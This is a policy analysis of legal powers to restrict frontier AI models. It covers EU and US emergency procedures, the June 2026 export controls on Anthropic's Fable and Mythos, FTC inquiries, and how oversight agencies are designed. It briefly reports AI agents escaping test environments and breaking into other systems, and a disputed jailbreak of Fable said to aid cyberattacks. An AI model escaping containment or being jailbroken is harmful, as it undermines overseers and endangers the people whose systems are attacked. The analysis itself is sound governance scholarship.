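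Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights found in the EU's general law on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the provider how to challenge it and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter.

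A provider can challenge a restriction in the EU's General Court as soon as the Commission adopts it, but the restriction stays in force unless the court suspends it. For fines, the EU's judges can also change the amount. European providers, and American providers selling in Europe, can therefore go to court sooner than they could under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. But Article 93 sets no date on which a restriction must end, so the Commission doesn't have to justify it again after 90 days.

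The European Commission can remove a model from the European market, but it can't order a company to stop training or using the model in California. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce give both orders.

If the Commission opens the investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg reported on 4 December, they may soon show how it intends to use these powers. A market restriction would be a strange remedy for the escapes of the companies' agents from test environments, since taking released products away from European customers wouldn't make the next test safer. Binding commitments on how the companies contain their models would fit the problem better, with a fine if the Commission finds that they neglected an existing duty. The companies could still argue that the Act doesn't cover testing.

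### Speed and error

A rough calculation helps show when an official should be able to act without waiting for a court. Suppose users gain $20 billion a year from Aldergate's model, or about $55 million a day. Stopping it costs them that much each day, whether or not it is dangerous. Stopping the model is worthwhile if that loss is smaller than the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model running, multiplied by the chance that the warning about it is correct.

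In the pathogen case, suppose that if the warning is correct, there is a 1% chance that someone uses the model in the next 30 days to cause a pandemic with $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is then $100 billion, or about $3.3 billion a day. Stopping the model would cost $55 million a day in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile even if the warning has only about a one-in-60 chance of being correct. If that chance were one in ten, waiting three days for a court would add about $1 billion in expected harm to avoid losing $165 million in benefits.

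Suppose instead that a cyberattack would do $1 billion in damage, roughly the bill's minimum for property damage, and has a 10% chance of happening within 30 days. The expected loss is about $3.3 million a day. Shutting the whole model down would cost users far more, even if the warning were certainly correct. The FRONTIER Act's definition of imminent catastrophic risk could cover both cases, and the Secretary could issue the same order in each.

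A narrower order would be easier to justify. If Aldergate could block only the hacking requests that cause the problem, and these made up 2% of the model's value to users, the block would cost about $1.1 million a day and be worthwhile if the warning had at least a one-in-three chance of being right. This is a good reason for Congress to require officials to choose the least restrictive order that deals with the danger. Officials would also have to check that the company can carry out a narrow order, since in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access for everyone after an export-control order that restricted only foreign nationals.

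These figures are invented, and nobody could calculate the real ones with confidence. They also leave out some effects. When one model goes offline, many users can switch to a competitor's, so the public loses less than $55 million a day. But Aldergate may lose those customers to its rivals for good. A mistaken order could therefore severely harm one company while doing modest harm to the public, which also makes the power attractive to an official with a grudge. And if companies expected an order whenever they reported a problem to the government, some would be slower to look for problems.

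Still, the comparison between orders lasting days and orders lasting weeks doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The argument for acting before a court rules is strong when someone could use a dangerous model tomorrow and waiting for a judge would take several days. It gets weaker each day, because the government has had more time to test the model and a judge has had more time to read the results. On these assumptions, a wrong order costs users about $165 million if it lasts three days, about $2.5 billion if it lasts 45 days, and about $7.4 billion if it lasts 135 days.

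The FRONTIER Act allows quick action at the start but then delays ordinary court review for much longer than quick action requires. Anthropic's draft has the opposite fault, at least for mass-casualty risks. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require the department to go to court within a week to keep the order in force, and to meet a higher burden of proof for a longer suspension. In the pathogen case, this would reduce safety by almost nothing, because the model would be offline while the judge considered the evidence.

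## Government control of model releases without a safety law

In June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce used a 2018 export-control law to stop two of the most capable AI models, although Congress has not given the Secretary an emergency power over such models. Their developer, Anthropic, shut them off worldwide within hours. The case shows how officials can use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, and it can be used to test the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

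### A review that companies could decline

Executive Order 14409 followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Ferren and Nguyen report in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that President Trump nearly signed a version in May that gave the government 90 days to review such models, but withdrew it over fears that the delay would help China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

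The security argument for a review is that defenders get the model first and can use it to find and patch holes in common software before attackers have the same tool. Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this will be hard to do. Holes are often easier to find than to fix, school districts and water plants are slow to install patches, and other models may soon have the same abilities. A month's head start therefore helps, but probably not very much.

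The 30 days are also a weaker limit than they seem. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), they come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. If Aldergate handed over a model on 1 March, its trusted partners could have it by 31 March, but the order sets no date by which the public could have it.

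Section 3 of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought the government was running a licensing system could not sue based on the disclaimer.

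### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a week after Trump signed the order. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to selected organisations. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

It was an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The department can send one without making a public rule. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes as a first step towards a published restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nvidia received such letters in 2025, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes.

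The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model, wherever they were. The company had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up with an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. By midnight, Anthropic had turned both models off for everyone.

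On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

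The controls lasted 18 days. The department ended them on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

### What officials feared and what Anthropic disputed

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown that it could jailbreak Fable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks described the jailbreak as allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

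Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company says the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It adds that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly, but concedes that somebody probably would one day.

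Both accounts could be partly right, since a jailbreak that finds trivial bugs in one demonstration may find serious ones in another. Researchers could settle the question by running the same requests on Fable, GPT-5.5 and a few other models and comparing how dangerous the results are. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the government makes its own assessments and that CAISI is the office responsible. But the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*), so outsiders can't tell whether the government's evidence was strong.

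The restriction was also a poor fit for the problem. If the company had found a way to keep the model running for Americans, an American could still have used Fable to write an attack and emailed it abroad. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign employees could keep away some of the engineers needed to fix the jailbreak.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on diversion, which means an item reaching a user, or being put to a use, other than the one declared. That regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go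 to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers mainly doubted whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. When a user in Toronto types a question, text comes back, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export unless the technology or source code itself was transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because its members thought the department didn't already have that power.

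The department could answer that access to a model gives away more than it used to, because a foreign laboratory can put millions of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing a finished program a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either.

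Rozenshtein, a law professor who called the government's authority plausible, suggested another legal basis for it. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so a model's dangerous answers could themselves be exports. That theory would support an order to block answers that help with hacking, but it is a weaker justification for banning foreigners from using Fable for other tasks, such as summarising contracts.

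The second ground had a more obvious gap, because a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries can't easily support a ban that also covers Canadian civilians. Mayer Brown accepted that there was a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use these models, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds. The government seems to have a strong case for blocking a transfer of weights to China, but its case for the order it actually gave looks weak.

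An American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended a week later, which probably left a judge with little to decide. Such challenges are also harder to win than most, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from much of the ordinary law on judicial review.

### One department and a private letter

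The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review a company's application for an export licence. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that nobody had held an interagency review before the June letter, and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Imposing the ban therefore required fewer departments than approving an exception to it might have.

Members of both parties were uneasy. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, and asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, without confirming or denying that there had been one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policies now came in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas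 Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. The bureau had requested $301 million, up from $122 million.

An interagency review would not have fully solved the problem, because the Defense Department would have had a say in it, and in June the department was in litigation with Anthropic in two courts.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

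That fight began in February, when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its Claude models for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. According to R Street, the government had never applied that label to an American company.

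Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which had opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

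On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also decided that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

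The case depended largely on whether a supplier must intend harm to be a supply-chain risk. The statute covers acts such as sabotage and manipulation of a system. The majority held that motive didn't matter, so a company that openly enforces limits on its own product can be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile parties. CCIA, a technology trade group, fears that the ruling lets the government threaten suppliers in ordinary contract negotiations. Anthropic said afterwards that it was considering seeking further review.

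Neither court ruled on the June letter, but the dispute is the main reason critics see it as retaliation. Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating the Commerce Department's action. He wrote that each new day confirmed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, Rozenshtein reports. The government also reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

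Other facts fit retaliation less well. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to help punish it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls in under three weeks, long before the Pentagon dispute ended. Anthropic called the order "a misunderstanding" on the day it arrived, though it had reason to be polite because it wanted its product back.

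If Sacks's account is right, the unequal treatment also has an innocent explanation. Officials compelled Anthropic to act because it had refused a request to fix or withdraw its model. Other companies had not refused, or had not been asked. On the public evidence, the retaliation claim is fairly strong against the Pentagon and unproven against the Commerce Department. One court accepted the claim against the Pentagon, and another rejected it under a different law.

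### From one order to a release system

The June letter also affected companies that never received one, including OpenAI. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

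The Center, a liberal think tank, argues that the voluntary review had become licensing in practice. R Street, a free-market think tank, had described the June letter as the preclearance that the executive order disclaimed. Their best evidence came from Kessler's testimony at the July hearing. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

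That answer links the executive order's request for cooperation to export-control law, which deals with items reaching the wrong hands abroad. The law keeps the two separate. If officials use export controls to punish companies that refuse to cooperate, companies face a licensing requirement that Congress never passed. Kessler may have meant only that dangerous models would face controls whether or not their makers cooperated, but a company's lawyer would be unwise to assume so.

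The government finished its review framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders were unsure even which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). De Mooy accepts that reviewing these models before release is reasonable and that some of the tests should stay secret. But she notes that the government has for decades published the technical limits that trigger export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its own methods classified. Officials could do the same here by listing the hacking abilities that lead to a review.

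She also proposes that a developer be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government names a legal power for holding it back and gives its reasons. This would be the most valuable change. A company has little reason to fear the review if it expects its model to clear by a known date, but without such a date it has to keep officials happy until they agree to the release.

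Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but nobody outside the process could check, because the government has not published its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

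The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also used a power that predates frontier AI, its authority to enforce the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

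On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Axios's source, cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives.

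Consumer-protection law is well suited to part of this subject. A company that advertises its agents as safe while hiding that they have broken into other people's systems may be deceiving its customers. The inquiry also gives the government information that companies currently have no federal duty to report.

The FTC can't shut down a model just by sending a letter. If a company resists a demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it, and it must normally sue or reach a settlement before it can change how a company behaves. It is also investigating several firms, which makes it harder to accuse it of singling one out. The timing of the October demands still hurt Anthropic, whether or not anyone intended it.

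The greater risk of overreach would come if the case settled. "Unfair" is a broad word, and a company eager to settle might accept years of detailed safety requirements that had not gone through a legislature or public rulemaking. The settlement would bind only the companies that signed it, so two developers with equally dangerous models could face different rules.

### Misuse or missing limits

Officials already had the power to stop models in June, or acted as if they did, and voting down the FRONTIER Act would leave that power unchanged. This weakens the argument critics of safety laws can make that June proves officials will abuse such a power.

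The best evidence of misuse is the promises the government got in return for lifting the controls. By 30 June, Anthropic had agreed to give federal officials its frontier models for testing before release, and to set up research teams to keep those models in line with government priorities. Four weeks earlier, the executive order had made giving officials this early access optional. Better testing is a sensible response to a jailbreak, but a general promise covering future models goes beyond the fault that officials said they had found in this one, and export-control law doesn't obviously entitle them to it.

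The lack of limits is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even if every official acted in good faith and the jailbreak was as bad as Sacks believed, Anthropic would still have received a letter without details of the security concern. The department that sent it had no duty to hold a hearing and no published standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify an order. Without those safeguards, a mistaken order would have been as hard to correct as a malicious one.

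Anthropic similarly supports letting the government block unsafe models, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and access to courts.

### The June facts under the FRONTIER Act

The table compares what happened with what section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would have required if the Act had been in force and Lutnick had used its emergency power on 12 June. The requirements come from the text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

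| Point | June 2026 | Under section 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons | No details of the concern, according to Anthropic | A description of the risk and the preliminary basis for the order |
| Chance to fix the fault | An informal request, according to Sacks | Formal notice first, unless the danger is too close |
| Way out | Negotiation | Written conditions for lifting the order, and any repair that would be enough |
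| Congress | Questions at a hearing in July | A copy of the order by 15 June |
| Latest end date | Up to the department | 27 July, unless a final order replaced it |
| Courts | A customer sued on 23 June | Constitutional claims only, until a final order |

Lutnick would first have had to decide that Fable presented an imminent catastrophic risk. For hacking, the bill counts help with a cyberweapon only if that help isn't otherwise publicly available. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, as Anthropic maintained, the order would have had no proper basis. The bill would therefore have required Lutnick to settle whether it could, which was the central factual dispute in June.

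The bill would also have made a narrower order easier to write. It lets the Secretary restrict particular uses of a model or ways of accessing it, or allow the model to run only with certain safeguards. An order to block hacking requests on Fable until Anthropic fixed the jailbreak would not have affected most users.

But the procedure would have been too slow to matter much. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, the Secretary could have waited until 13 July to rule, and the actual controls ended on 30 June. Section 8 would have given the company better reasons and perhaps a faster repair, but it would not have provided an independent decision-maker in those 18 days.

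### Whether an order about diversion would escape

Lutnick might not have used section 8, since the export-control law would still have been in force. The bill's sponsors anticipated this and included an exclusivity clause, under which any federal official, including the president, can use only section 8 to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

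The clause covers a government action only if it is taken "in whole or in substantial part, on the ground that" the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter gave a different reason, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The department referred to "diversion risks" again when Lutnick loosened the controls on 26 June, and again on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

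Anthropic would have a reasonable argument that the label was wrong. Officials had asked it to repair the model's safeguards, which fits a concern that the model was dangerous. A concern about diversion would more naturally lead to checks on who the customers are. Sacks had also talked about a cyberweapon, and the bill covers help with cyberweapons. A judge considering the whole record could find that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason.

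The government would probably win, though, if its lawyers were careful. Foreign spies could do great harm with a model without killing fifty people or destroying a billion dollars in property, so diversion is a real and separate ground for control. The department would write the record itself, and appeals would go to the same Washington court that deferred to the Pentagon on national security in September.

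The clause would also give officials a reason to describe the danger as smaller than they thought it was. A Secretary who believed that Fable might cause a catastrophe would have to follow section 8, with its hearing and deadlines, but one who feared something less serious could use export controls and avoid those requirements.

Congress could fix this by basing the clause on what an order does. Any order that cut off a model's ordinary customers because of the model's abilities or weak safeguards would have to go through section 8, however the government described the risk. Export controls would still cover transfers of weights and sales to named foreign users or countries, where officials need to act quickly and few Americans lose anything. Some orders would be hard to classify, such as a ban on all users in a large friendly country, but the June letter would not have been one of them.

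Even a better clause would do little about requests like the one OpenAI accepted, because a request isn't enforceable and a company that has agreed to wait is unlikely to sue. Congress could at least require the government to publish, within a few days, every request that a developer delay or limit a release, and the reason for it. Competitors and customers would then know that the government had requested the delay, and an official who asked one company to wait would have to explain why its rival did not.

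## How oversight bodies are set up

In June 2026, the Commerce Department alone judged the evidence against Anthropic's models, imposed the controls and decided when to lift them. A safety law can split these tasks among several offices or give them all to one. Legislators also have to decide who appoints and who can dismiss the head of the oversight body, where its money comes from and how to attract people who understand the models.

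### What legislators have to choose

The quickest way to set up an oversight body is to put a new office inside an existing department. The office can use the department's lawyers and accountants, and it answers to elected leaders, who can also pressure it. An independent commission has several members serving overlapping fixed terms, and ideally nobody can dismiss them over policy disagreements. Commissions tend to be slower, and recent court rulings have made the protection from dismissal unreliable at the federal level.

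Who can dismiss an official often matters more than who appointed them. The Senate votes on an appointment once, but an official who can be fired at any time needs the continued approval of whoever can fire them.

If an agency is funded by yearly appropriations, legislators can restrain it when it goes too far, but they can also cut its budget for angering a powerful company. Fees on developers are steadier but make the agency dependent on a handful of firms. This dependence is less corrupting when the fees are compulsory, because a company can't withhold payment after an unwelcome decision.

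A law can also give testing, rulemaking and enforcement to one office or divide them among several. If one office does all three, the people who understand a test can write the rule that depends on it. But that office also decides whether a company has broken its rules, using tests it designed.

An oversight body can fail by becoming a politician's weapon, by being too weak to do its job, or by coming to serve the companies it oversees. Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, letting an agency hire and fire outside civil-service rules helps it recruit engineers quickly, but also lets a political appointee fire an engineer whose test results are inconvenient.

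### SB 1047's regulator, version by version

California legislators worked through most of these choices in 2024, when they redesigned SB 1047's regulator twice in five months.

The March version of the bill would have put a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology, which mainly oversees the state's own computer systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the division would write safety guidance, accredit outside auditors, publish anonymised incident reports and advise the attorney general on possible violations. It would also draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by an AI model. It could not fine a company or stop a model, because only the attorney general could ask a court to do either.

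Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making a mass-casualty weapon much easier to build. If it could, it would certify this to the division under penalty of perjury and explain why. If it couldn't, it could still train the model, but needed a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and a yearly certification signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

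Perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false, so opponents overstated the risk when they warned that the perjury clause could send people to prison over an uncertain forecast. The bill also excused a good-faith mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model. Still, a cautious lawyer would probably have advised against certifying anything.

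The division's guidance was a better reason to worry, because developers had to incorporate all "covered guidance", which included any guidance the division issued. The division could therefore, in effect, write binding rules.

The Department of Technology was also a poor place to put the division because the same bill let the department accept private donations for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. AI companies were the obvious donors, so the department could have been asking them for money while its division reviewed their certifications.

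By June, legislators had moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, one each from industry, academia and the open-source community, and legislative leaders would appoint the other two. CalCompute stayed with the Department of Technology, which removed the conflict over donations. The division also gained the power to charge fees and, from 2027, to update the computing thresholds.

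Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) responded that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the bill did not create a state-sponsored licensing regime. The committee was strictly right about licensing, because no official would approve individual models. But from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division before using a model commercially or releasing it, so critics who saw this as indirect licensing had a point.

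In August, legislators dropped the division and the criminal penalties for perjury. Anthropic had asked them not to create a new agency, and it gave the amended bill measured support. Kohler (2024) explains in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the amendments made the attorney general the main overseer as well as the enforcer. Developers would send incident reports and statements of compliance to the attorney general. The Government Operations Agency would write the audit rules and safety guidance and update the thresholds. The board, now with nine members, would have to approve each of these before it took effect. Developers would have to only consider the guidance, not follow it.

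| Version | Body | Who appoints or runs it | Main powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The department | Guidance that developers must follow; review of sworn certifications; accreditation of auditors |
| June 2024 | The division, moved and placed under a five-member board | Governor names three members, legislative leaders two | Similar, plus fees and control of the computing thresholds |
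| August 2024 | Nine-member board, with no division | Governor names five members, legislative leaders four | Approval of another agency's rules and guidance |

The governor would have had considerable influence over the final board, despite rules meant to keep it independent. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required members to be free of outside influence and said they could not "seek or take instructions from another". But members served at the pleasure of whoever had appointed them, so a governor could replace an appointee over a vote without ever openly instructing them. The governor would also have appointed a majority of the board and its executive officer, and controlled the agency whose rules the board reviewed. The board might have caught careless work by the agency's staff, but it would rarely have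 stopped a determined governor.

The rules on conflicts of interest were stricter. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, although one seat was reserved for the AI industry. This ban would have excluded an employee with shares in a large developer, but not someone from a smaller firm that depended on the large developers or competed with them.

If the Government Operations Agency had missed the 2027 deadline for new thresholds, the original ones would have stayed in force, so a delay would not have suspended the law. To keep the agency from drifting, the bill also required its audit rules and guidance to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That would have given California some federal expertise, but also given a new president some influence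 over state policy. In June 2025, less than a year after the Legislature passed the bill, the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new mission.

The August version still had critics on both sides. Kohler reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed any regulation of how companies develop models. Representative Zoe Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too immature for such requirements. Others complained that the amendments had weakened the bill, partly by limiting what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred.

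Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message was mainly about which models the bill covered, so it did not settle whether California should have a specialist regulator.

### California and New York after the veto

SB 53 divides the work among existing state offices instead of creating a new board or division. These are the Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general, the Department of Technology and the Government Operations Agency, which hosts the group planning CalCompute. As a result, nobody had to wait for a new agency to open, and no single official has enough power to make regulatory capture worthwhile.

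No California office is responsible for judging whether a company's framework is adequate. The emergency office has experience with urgent warnings about floods and fires, and the attorney general's lawyers know how to build a legal case. It isn't clear that either office employs people who can tell whether a test for dangerous biology skills was sound. If the state adopts the November recommendations for state-set standards and emergency shutdowns, someone will have to write the standards and decide when a shutdown is needed. California would then need something close to the division that legislators removed in 2024.

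The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 did not create a new office, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments added one in the Department of Financial Services. The office handles incident reports, makes rules and must publish an annual report. Large developers share its costs.

The department already works this way with banks and insurers, which pay for most of its budget through assessments. Since 2017 it has also required them to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets. The new office starts with a source of income, experienced lawyers and a parent agency used to being unpopular with large companies. AI scientists may be harder to find, since the department's examiners mostly know about capital reserves and insurance claims.

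The governor chooses the department's head, with the consent of the state senate. The attorney general, whom voters elect separately, enforces the Act. A governor who wanted to use the Act against a disfavoured company could influence the rules but could not order a lawsuit. California has the same division of power. The division already existed in both states, and it is probably the best protection against political misuse in either state's law.

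### Four federal designs

All the federal proposals described here would put the new body in the Commerce Department. They differ on who appoints its head and who judges whether a model is safe enough.

| Design | Head | Who appoints the head | Who assesses models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate bill, December 2024 | Under Secretary for AI Safety | President, with Senate consent | The developer, using the office's test; the office reviews the results |
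| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Director of CAISI | Commerce Secretary | Licensed private verifiers; CAISI also runs its own tests |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under Secretary for AI Security | Commerce Secretary | Licensed private verifiers |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Assistant secretary heading an Office of AI Security | President, with Senate consent | Evaluators whom the government assigns |

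The earliest design gives the most power to one office. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate in the last days of the congressional session. Its AI Safety Review Office would design a test for new models, write the scoring rubric and review each developer's results. The Under Secretary could then prohibit a model's release if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

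A developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who supervises the Under Secretary. If the office took its full 90 days and sent notice of a ban five days later, and the developer appealed immediately, the Secretary could take another 90 days to answer. The developer could therefore wait about six months in total.

However, the bill let the office require tests only for weapons and hacking risks, not for other risks such as political bias. The office also could not change the definition of a covered model, since the Secretary could only recommend changes to Congress. An official with a grudge could have blocked a model, but only after finding a weapons or hacking risk.

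Its staffing plan is the most careful of the four. Eight named agencies, including the NSA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. The office would need experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The Under Secretary could hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil-service rules, which would have the mixed effects described earlier.

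The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 draft, would instead have built on CAISI. It would have let the Secretary pay the centre's experts up to the vice president's salary. Large developers and licensed verifiers would have paid fees into a separate Treasury account, which the director could have spent without asking Congress again. The fees could not have exceeded the centre's costs, so the centre would have had no incentive to raise them in order to grow.

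The draft also shows how awkward it is for one body to handle both cooperative testing and regulation. Much of CAISI's work depends on companies sharing information voluntarily, so the draft barred any government from using information that a company gave CAISI under CAISI's listed duties "to regulate an activity" of that company. But those duties included running the private verifier system and referring violations to the Attorney General. Read literally, the ban could have covered the evidence CAISI needed for a referral. Congress could have solved this by protecting only voluntary submissions or by giving the two jobs to different offices.

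The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework so far, but said it should not pass as written and wanted somewhat stronger federal authorities. One problem was that the section creating the centre would have expired after three years, so a scientist who left a well-paid job to work there would have joined an office that was due to close.

In July, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act gave most of these duties to an Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Commerce Secretary appoint this official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce. The post suggests that the difference is left over from the June draft, in which the Secretary chose CAISI's director. That seems more likely than a plan to avoid the Senate.

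The Under Secretary is still powerful but has little independence. The bill sets no term and no grounds for dismissal, so the Secretary could presumably dismiss the Under Secretary at any time. This weakens one of the few internal checks on emergency orders, the requirement that the Secretary consult the Under Secretary before issuing one. For example, an Under Secretary who thought Aldergate's model was safe could risk dismissal by telling the Secretary so.

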